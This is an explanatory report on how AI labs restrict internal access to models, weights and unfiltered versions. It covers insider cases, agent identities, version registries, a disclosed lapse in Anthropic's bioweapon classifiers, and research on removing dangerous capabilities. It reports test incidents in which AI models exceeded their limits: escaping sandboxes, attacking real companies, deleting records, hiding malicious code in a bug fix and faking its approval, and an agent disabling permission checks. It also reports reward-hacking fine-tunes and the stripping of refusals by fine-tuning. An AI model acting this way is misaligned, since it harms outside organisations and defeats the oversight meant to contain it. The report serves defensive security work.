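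OpenAI staff reportedly work under a practice called "tenting", which limits sensitive projects to approved employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing the work in shared office space. One person told the newspaper that people ended up with access to either everything or nothing. Some CIA employees similarly believed that admission to a compartment entitled them to all of its contents.

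The multi-product companies have mostly said what they would do with a sufficiently dangerous model. If a model had a high-risk capability, Microsoft's February 2025 framework would largely restrict access to the model's weights to core research, safety and security teams. Meta's framework, from the same month, would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts. Neither framework specifies how many people would have access.

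Amazon's disclosures are more about machines. Its cloud servers use a design called Nitro, which Amazon says gives its own operators no way to log in to the underlying computer or read the memory of a customer's workload. If Calder's servers worked like this, Calder would no longer have to trust the engineers who maintain them with the model weights, but it would still have to trust whoever administers the account that owns the weights.

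Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend tiers of internal access based on need and possibly on security clearance. Selected, vetted staff would have full access, while teams such as sales would have limited access or none. The proposal draws partly on existing limits on internal access in other industries, such as those in laboratories that handle dangerous biological agents.

At Calder, forty vetted defenders might use the flaw-finding model with its filters off, other engineers might use it with the filters on, and sales staff might have only the version that customers can buy. This limit would hardly affect the sales team's work, because they have no reason to demonstrate something they cannot sell. It is harder to decide how much access to give a product manager who is considering whether to build on the model. The manager needs to know what the model can do but may not need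 to use it personally, and watching an authorised colleague use it for an hour might be enough.

### Insider cases at Google and OpenAI

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Ding helped develop the software for the data centres that train and run large AI models. Google gave Ding access to confidential material for that job, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Ding therefore had a need to know at least some of it.

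Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account. They covered Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding was in talks during this time to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. Prosecutors also alleged that Ding evaded Google's data-loss controls and arranged to seem present at a US office while in China.

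In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that the theft would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

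Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That description helped Ding in court, but it raises doubts about the access controls, because even a disorganized theft involved uploads that continued for nearly a year. Like Klaus Fuchs, Ding belonged in the approved group, so the controls that could have worked were limits on outbound data and human review of the logs.

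OpenAI has two more recent cases, and neither has reached a final outcome. In October 2026 the FBI arrested one of its engineers after the company found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that executives used the room for highly confidential meetings, including ones about research and product plans. Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The engineer has been ordered to remain in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, but is presumed innocent.

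In the other case, a dispute with Apple, OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple (Stanciuc, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, 2026). Apple denies the claims and says its own review found no evidence for them (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts*, 2026).

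These three cases concern documents and conversations, which interface-only access does not protect, rather than stolen weights or an employee who used a model to cause harm. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge that a rival needs to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) addresses this gap by extending the five-level approach to the know-how that improves AI systems, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

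### How the risk grows with the number of people

These cases, like CERT's, cannot show how often employees abuse their access, but a calculation with an invented rate can still show why the number of people matters. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of abusing it in a given year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people and a chance *p* for each, the probability of at least one abuser is

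1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the probability of at least two is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

| People with access | At least one abuser in a year | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 500 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 9% |

If one person can take the weights alone, Calder's yearly risk of theft with 5,000 authorised people is 39 per cent. Under a two-person rule, a thief needs an accomplice, and the risk falls to at most 9 per cent. It is probably well below that, because two abusers in a company of that size would have to find and trust each other. Cutting the list to 50 people without a two-person rule reduces the risk much more, to 0.5 per cent. With both measures, the risk is about 1 in 80,000.

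The choice of second person also matters. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 are security staff, and only they can approve requests from the other 4,980. A theft would then need at least one abuser in each group, which has about a 0.08 per cent chance. Calder would get most of the benefit of a short list without taking access away from anyone.

These figures depend on approvers reading what they approve. If they approved one bad request in ten, and each abuser tried once, a lone abuser would succeed in about 5 per cent of years. That would eliminate most of the gain from the separate security group.

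The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a foreign intelligence service may recruit several people in one office, or layoffs may anger a whole team. For the same average rate, such clustering makes it less likely that there is any abuser but usually more likely that there are two together, which would weaken a two-person rule. The rate is also a guess, and changing it changes the result considerably. At 1 in 100,000, the 39 per cent would fall to 5 per cent, and at 1 in 1,000 it would exceed 99 per cent. The calculation leaves out careless staff and stolen logins, which would add to the risk in every row.

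Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, and the table shows why. The table leaves out what the other 4,950 people could have done with the weights, but query access would probably be enough for most of them.

### When an AI agent borrows a login

All these controls are designed to identify a person, but requests increasingly come from programs. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using other software. The simplest way for a Calder researcher to run an agent is under the researcher's own login. The researcher has already touched the hardware key, and the account belongs to the right groups, so the agent can reach every file and model that the researcher can. The access system checks credentials and cannot distinguish requests a person chose to make from those an agent chose to make.

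This is much like Sandhu's example of Dick and the text editor. The researcher may be loyal, but the agent reads web pages and other people's code, and some of that text may contain instructions that the agent follows. An agent that only needs to fix a bug in a test file could then open a restricted biology model, and the log would show the researcher's name.

Borrowed logins also weaken the two-person rule. If one engineer's agent requests access to the weights and another engineer's agent approves it, the same model may be both requester and approver. The headcount calculation no longer holds either, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

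The usual proposal is to give AI agents their own identities. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that each agent carry its own credentials and a token that records whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. In 2025, Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, a commercial product along these lines that lists a company's agents in the same directory as its employees.

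At Calder, an agent could then do only what both its own permissions and its user's allow. If a researcher with access to the code store, the flaw-finding model and the biology model starts a coding agent with access to the code store and a set of test machines, the agent can reach only the code store. The log names both the agent and the researcher. Anthropic would need this information for its planned monitoring to distinguish human insiders from AI ones.

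Someone still has to decide what each agent may do. A team that starts hundreds of agents a day will be tempted to give them all the same broad permissions, much as the US Navy ended up giving all its ships the same keys.

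## Controlling fine-tunes and versions without safeguards

Permissions for people and agents protect a company only if it knows which model version each of them will reach, because a helpful-only snapshot will answer requests that the public version refuses. Most of the evidence on how companies control such versions comes from Anthropic, a specialised lab, and the most informative parts are its accounts of its own mistakes.

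### Why companies keep versions without safeguards

The clearest reason to reduce or remove safeguards is capability testing, which refusals would distort. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside cyber evaluators work with reduced safeguards to measure a model's abilities accurately, and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards for defensive purposes.

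Red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, need versions of a model with and without safeguards. They attack the complete public system to test whether its classifiers catch the attack, and run the same attack with the classifiers off to test what the model would do if those failed.

Companies also need bad answers as training data, and a contractor cannot mark a dangerous answer as bad if a filter has replaced it with an error message. But most rating work has nothing to do with weapons, and someone comparing two holiday itineraries does not need a model with its biology filter off. A need-to-know rule would therefore give only a small share of contractors access to unfiltered models.

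### How further training removes safeguards

Refusal training changes the same weights that store everything else a model has learned. Fine-tuning changes those weights again, and if the new examples include no dangerous requests, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues overcame the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, but later models still learn through changes to their weights.

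A more recent experiment at Anthropic shows that the new data need not mention weapons or hacking to make a model misbehave. Researchers further trained a large Claude model on 80 real practice tasks that a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic chose the tasks because they were flawed, so the experiment cannot show how often an ordinary product fine-tune would go wrong. But it suggests that Calder's search team could damage the lab's safety work without using any dangerous material.

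*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes how Anthropic accidentally trained a model to misbehave. Because of a bug, a dataset meant to teach the model to report its own bad behaviour also taught it to perform that behaviour. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point to continue harmful text that someone else had written as the start of its response. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point, and that run produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a company keeps snapshots from a faulty run, an employee who finds them later won't be able to tell from the files alone that they are faulty.

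Blocking classifiers survive fine-tuning because they are separate programs. They protect the new version only if someone connects them to it.

### What a version registry records

A registry is a database with an entry for each version of a model. Calder's might contain these:

| Version | Parent | Safeguards confirmed by testing | Owner | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | None | Training lead | Making new versions |
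| Helpful-only | Base | None | Evaluation lead | Capability tests in a sealed environment, until 30 June |
| Public | Base | Refusals, biology and cyber classifiers | Serving lead | General staff and customer use |
| Search | Public | Classifiers only | Search lead | Trials by the search team |

Each entry should also hold a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file. Renaming the file would not change the code, so the serving platform could use the code to look up the entry and see which classifiers must run. It could refuse to load any weights that have no entry.

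A fine-tune's registry entry should start with all its parent's restrictions, as with Bell and LaPadula's labels. It should list none of the parent's safeguards until someone has tested them again on the fine-tune, so the search version's entry doesn't list refusals even though its parent had them. A distilled model's entry should also list its teacher as a parent.

Recording each model's parent becomes more valuable as versions multiply. If every version had three fine-tunes, one base model would have 39 descendants after three generations. When a researcher discovers a dangerous skill in the base model, Calder can look up all 39 in the registry and call their owners instead of having to ask around. The registry still misses anything made outside the approved systems, including a model fine-tuned from weights kept on a laptop.

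Companies disclose little about such records. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists all Claude models by release date. Its policy page still includes a similar proposal for code, from October 2024, to require software packages to carry a record of their origin (Anthropic, 2026). Neither document describes a registry that controls which models can run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell model registries to their cloud customers, and Amazon's can record whether someone has approved each version. These companies have the technology, but that is not evidence that they use it to track their own frontier models.

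### Blocking classifiers and the flags that skip them

In the same October 2024 plans, Anthropic intended one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The second would update a danger score with each new fragment of text, so that the system could stop an answer partway through. Slower, more powerful classifiers would examine conversations afterwards. A classifier can therefore leave a record for reviewers as well as stop an answer.

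Some users have a good reason to work with a model without classifiers restricting its output. Anthropic allows this for certain users after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Software usually implements such an exemption with a flag, a marker attached to a request that makes the serving system treat it differently.

An "internal" flag is a poor basis for an exemption because it describes only where a request came from. Calder's forty security staff need the cyber classifier off, but they don't need help with pathogens any more than the sales team does. Their exemption should cover one classifier, one group, one purpose and a limited period. It should turn off blocking but leave scoring and logging on. If a request's flag is missing or unfamiliar, every classifier should run.

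Exemptions become riskier when agents have them, because instructions planted on a web page could hijack an exempt agent. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a bioweapon this way. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) outlines the company's economic argument that anyone who could reliably hijack such agents could already profit by using them as free computing power, yet no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is reasonable evidence against large-scale hijacking but weaker evidence against a single attack, because a weapon-maker would need far fewer answers than a business reselling stolen computing.

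### Eleven months without blocking classifiers

Anthropic disclosed on 14 August 2026 that an internal-use flag had caused a serious failure. The disclosure is in the chemical and biological weapons section of its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives a detailed account.

In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 400,000 a day. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

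Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated weapon-makers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The platforms' traffic may have carried the flag because they served Anthropic's own training work, but most of the people using them were not Anthropic employees. The flag turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers received no warning. The conversations were still saved, which made a later search possible.

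The gap probably lasted much longer because that record was lost. When Anthropic eventually searched the old conversations, it found more than three high-risk transcripts for each day of the gap. A working log would have shown such conversations going unblocked day after day, and someone would probably have asked why.

### What the retrospective review could find

For the search, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

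| Origin of flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

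That conclusion is plausible, since very few people want to build such weapons and a contractor's job would be an unusual way to start. But the review is weaker evidence for it than the numbers might suggest. Anthropic had said that a red-teaming job was a likely way for a dangerous person to get access, yet red-teaming transcripts were the ones its staff only sampled. If the 30 sampled transcripts came from the 378, and ten of those 378 had been real misuse, there was about a 43 per cent chance that the sample would miss all ten. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone manually reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Most were probably legitimate tests, but a malicious employee's requests would have been in that group.

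The search also relied on what people typed, so it could have missed a bland question that drew a dangerous answer, or a project spread over many harmless-looking questions. Anthropic raises the second problem elsewhere in the same report. According to ai.rud.is, the company argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days partly because some steps towards a bioweapon look dangerous only when a reviewer sees them together.

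Anthropic thinks serious help with a weapon takes repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi replies that a person stuck on one step might need only one good answer. Who is right depends on whether a weapon-maker typically lacks general guidance or a few specific facts, and counting flagged transcripts cannot settle that.

Anthropic later revised its rating of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Its February 2026 report, written while the gap was still open, rated that risk as very low but "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now says the risk at that time was low. The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, meaning harm from a model's own bad conduct, from very low to low. Anthropic made that second change mainly because of the cybersecurity incidents described below.

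The company also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar gaps it didn't know about. This may be the most important admission, because it applies to every other control that staff assume is running. A simple defence would be to send a harmless test request through every route each day and raise an alarm if the classifier doesn't react. Such a test could have revealed the problem on the contractor platforms within a day.

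This part of Anthropic's Risk Report has had little outside checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers a different section and is based only on the report itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could have requested an external review of the whole report but had not done so by publication.

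### The API key and the reports about Mythos

A separate failure on the same platforms involved an API key, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. Anyone who has the key can usually send requests as if they were its owner.

Someone outside Anthropic tipped the company off in April 2026. It found that a handful of people working for its data-labelling vendors had got hold of a key through a flaw in a data collection platform, and had used it to query models that had nothing to do with their jobs. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without blocking biological classifiers.

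Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. After reviewing the logs, Anthropic judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees that weapons work was unlikely and worries more that the contractors could have collected the model's answers to train a copy of it.

The 90-minute response was fast, but Anthropic learned of the problem from an outsider. At Calder, a key should work only for the models its owner is allowed to use. A contractor who stole a key meant for rating a small model could then use only that model. An alert whenever a rating account calls an unreleased model would also help.

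Press reports that month described something very similar. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez relays a Bloomberg story about a private group on Discord, a chat service. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's account | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| When | Tip in April; Mythos Preview reachable for about two weeks | From the day of its announcement in April; still open when Bloomberg reported it |
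| Who | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A handful of users, one of them a contractor for Anthropic |
| How | A platform flaw that yielded an API key | The contractor's access, plus a guess about where the model was |
| Where | The vendor environment | "One of our third-party vendor environments", according to Anthropic |

These are probably the same event. The model, the month and the kind of system match. The duration also roughly matches, because the group's access began earlier in April and Quiroz-Gutierrez was writing on the 23rd. The methods could also be compatible, since the contractors might have needed a key to gain entry and a guess to find the right model. The guess reportedly drew on information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

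The two events may not be the same, though. None of these accounts identifies them as one event, and getting a key through a flaw is different from making a lucky guess. Until Anthropic clarifies whether they are the same, counting them as two incidents could count one incident twice.

### Outside testers and models without cyber safeguards

The contractor cases involved people who should not have had unfiltered access. In 2026, models also caused problems when authorized testers were using them.

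Anthropic had hired a partner to build capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without cyber safeguards. The instructions told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In a later assessment, Anthropic described four incidents:

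- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
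- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

The company disclosed the first three on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts with internet access, and in August staff found the Opus 4.6 case, which had gone unnoticed since January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

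Anthropic later tested its usual safeguards and found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July. Removing these safeguards was reasonable for a capability test, but it left the test environment as almost the only barrier between the model and the public, and that environment was misconfigured.

Government testing without safeguards has also caused problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that governments' expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis helps them evaluate specific attacks. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with safeguards removed and internet access deliberately allowed. According to ai.rud.is, models took 19 actions against real targets across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them,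 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it.

The tester, the model version and the purpose were all legitimate, so an entitlement that specified only those three would not have prevented any of this. It would also have needed to specify where the model could run and which networks it could reach.

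### New requirements for partners and staff

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and then set conditions for resuming them. The conditions apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards, but customers who use safeguarded models are exempt. On 31 August, Anthropic listed the main practices:

1. Run each test in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that by default can connect only to the model's API. Keep the API keys outside it, and check the setup before every evaluation.
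2. Before testing begins, have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision and without internet access.
3. Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model faced with an impossible task may look for one elsewhere.
4. State which targets, actions and networks are allowed. Write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since the second may turn out to be false.
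5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as they happen, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

The first practice would have prevented the four capture-the-flag incidents if testers had followed it. It would have helped less in the British tests, where the internet connection was intentional. For unreleased models that need such a connection, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. The company was still writing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards outside evaluations.

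Anthropic says it follows the same rules in its own cyber tests. It also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the action runs, then ends the task. For everyday work, it was building controls on internal inference (running models for its own staff). These should prevent employees from accidentally starting agents with weaker protections than the tests now have.

An accident at Anthropic shows why such controls are needed. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It learned about the agents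 only because the jobs had disappeared.

The new controls would very likely have blocked those agents from skipping the permission checks, but monitoring still did not cover every employee or all work on such clusters. Calder could reduce the same risk by making the strictest settings the default for every agent. A team wanting looser settings would need a registry entry with a named owner and an end date, and old instructions could not silently restore an expired exemption.

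## Building models that lack or lock a dangerous capability

Refusal training, blocking classifiers and entitlements restrict access to a dangerous ability without removing it from the model, so a stolen key or an exemption that nobody revokes can still expose it. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that never acquire the ability, or that store it in a part staff can remove. Calder could then give most teams a version without the ability and keep the complete version for a few.

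Most of this research comes from Anthropic and its collaborators, the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and universities. The main experiments used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters (weights), far smaller than frontier models. They also mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. These experiments are evidence about what is technically possible, but they don't show what any company does.

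### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is to delete text about a dangerous topic before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology related to biological weapons:

1. They used an AI model to pick out key terms from about 24,000 documents on the topic.
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90 per cent contained too few to raise concern and went straight into the training set.
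3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and discarded those it scored as too risky.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the key terms had flagged, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

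The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to bioweapons but not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original set, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their performance on unrelated subjects showed no overall loss.

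Deleting whole documents also removes harmless text, such as the rest of a greenhouse farming article that contains one sentence on salmonella. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, treating medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring one to preserve. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model began an answer with "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects.

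Models filtered this way can still learn to refuse. After refusal training, the best token-filtered model turned down medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it refused ordinary requests about as often. But the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so if Calder filtered out a whole field, it might struggle to train the model to treat some questions in that field differently from others.

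Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so every additional version needs its own training run. Calder would also have to choose the topics to filter out before training, but companies sometimes discover a dangerous ability only when staff start using the model.

Filtered models can also use information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. An internal search tool that could reach the lab's virology papers might therefore give every employee some of the knowledge the filter removed.

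The same weakness could be useful for access control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when working with trusted users. The company would then have to confine a set of documents, which is much easier than confining an ability. The team designed its questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the passage, so it is unclear how much expertise the database would restore for tasks that take more than looking up a fact, such as designing an experiment.

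### Storing knowledge in a removable part

Developers can instead train a model on the dangerous text but control where it stores what it learns. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how changing that weight would affect the model's error. Cloud and colleagues proposed *Gradient Routing* (2024), which multiplies these gradients by numbers that depend on the data, usually 1 or 0, so that text on a chosen topic changes only a chosen region of the network. Developers can later delete that region.

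The original method blocked gradients as they travelled back through the network, which also disturbed learning elsewhere. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculate every gradient normally and set some to zero just before the weights change. They call this selective gradient masking. Let F be the removable weights, R the remaining weights, g_F and g_R their gradients, and η the size of each training step. In simplified form, the update after a biology article is

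F ← F − η · g_F

R ← R − η · 0 = R.

Suppose a removable weight is 0.20 with a gradient of −0.4, a remaining weight is 0.50 with a gradient of 0.3, and η is 0.1. Ordinary training would change the weights to 0.24 and 0.47. Masked training would also change the removable weight to 0.24 but would leave the remaining weight at 0.50.

Other text needs different treatment:

| Text | When the model predicts it | When the model learns from it |
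|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only F changes |
| Confidently labelled as something else | F is set to zero | Only R changes |
| Uncertain | All weights are active | All weights can change |

During training, developers set F to zero for some of the ordinary text so that the rest of the network learns to work without F. After training, they set F to zero permanently.

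Masking has an advantage over filtering when text is hard to classify. If a filter misses a paragraph about viruses, the whole model learns from it. With masking, the removable weights have already specialised in biology, so they tend to absorb most of what the paragraph teaches. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, the remaining weights learned only about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

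Their more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. About 4 per cent of the training text was biology. The table shows how much less training computing an ordinary model would have needed to predict each kind of text equally well, so a larger number means a greater loss:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
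|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers are gains, because the computing saved by filtering went to general subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter but lost about 5 per cent of the computing spent on general ability, which is expensive in a frontier training run. The 38 per cent loss in related subjects might matter more to Calder, since any product team working on health questions would notice it.

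Masking also produces two models from one run, because the company can keep a copy from before the deletion. In the main experiment, however, that complete copy was poor at biology too. An ordinary model would have needed 85 per cent less computing to match it, so Calder's approved biologists would have had special access to a model that was weak in their subject. When Shilov and colleagues loosened the masking, that figure fell to 30 per cent, but the figure after deletion also fell, from 99 per cent to 88, which means the general version kept more biology. A company would have to decide how much ability to give up in the experts' version to remove more biology from the general one.

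### Sixteen versions from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each topic. These groups are called modules. If h_in is the list of numbers entering a layer, E₁ is its general-purpose part and E₂ to E₅ are four modules, the output is

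h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in) + m₅E₅(h_in).

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, so four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. These correspond closely to Bell and LaPadula's categories. For example, a biologist labelled {bio} could use the general model plus the virology module.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. During training, a virology paper always changed the virology module but changed the general-purpose weights only half the time.

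With a module turned off, the model did about as badly on that module's topic as a model trained without the topic's data. Its performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Filtering needed five training runs to cover the five combinations compared in the experiment, while GRAM needed one.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the GRAM model with a topic switched off predicted text on that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 60 per cent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model at 85 per cent. Even the lower figure is high partly because much of predicting a virology paper, for example, is predicting ordinary English, which the model can still do.

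A simpler alternative did nearly as well as GRAM in the main test. Developers train a general model on filtered data, then freeze it and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each restricted topic. The adapters worked well one at a time but, unlike GRAM's modules, interfered with each other when switched on together. If few people at Calder needed two restricted topics at once, adapters would probably be the better choice, because the lab could add them after the main training run without redesigning it.

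The team repeated the tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more of the removed subject it lost compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at removed subjects than the smaller ones. Capability thresholds are set in absolute terms, because what a weapon-maker could do with a model depends on its remaining ability rather than on how much it lost.

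*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general ability without degrading a model. The GRAM results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for some subjects in small models, but they do not settle the question, because the tests measured text prediction rather than task performance. No one yet knows whether post-training would blur the separation between modules.

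### Keys and permissions inside the model

A company could also leave dangerous knowledge in the model but lock it behind a credential. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to use all its knowledge when an authorised user supplies an assigned key, and to withhold the restricted part otherwise. The paper reports that, in two test applications, this method controlled access effectively and kept the model generally useful.

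Locking a capability behind a key requires only one model, but it is a weaker barrier than removing the capability. A key that users type can end up in a shared prompt or a log. Changing a leaked key would probably mean training the model again, whereas Calder's login system can cancel a person's access in seconds. The lock is also learned behaviour, so further training might weaken it, as it can weaken a refusal.

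*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs, without extra training, to steer its answers towards what the user's permissions allow. *Permit* (2026) is another method of this type. These methods could help restrict employees who use a model through an interface, but anyone with the weights could run the model without the adjustment.

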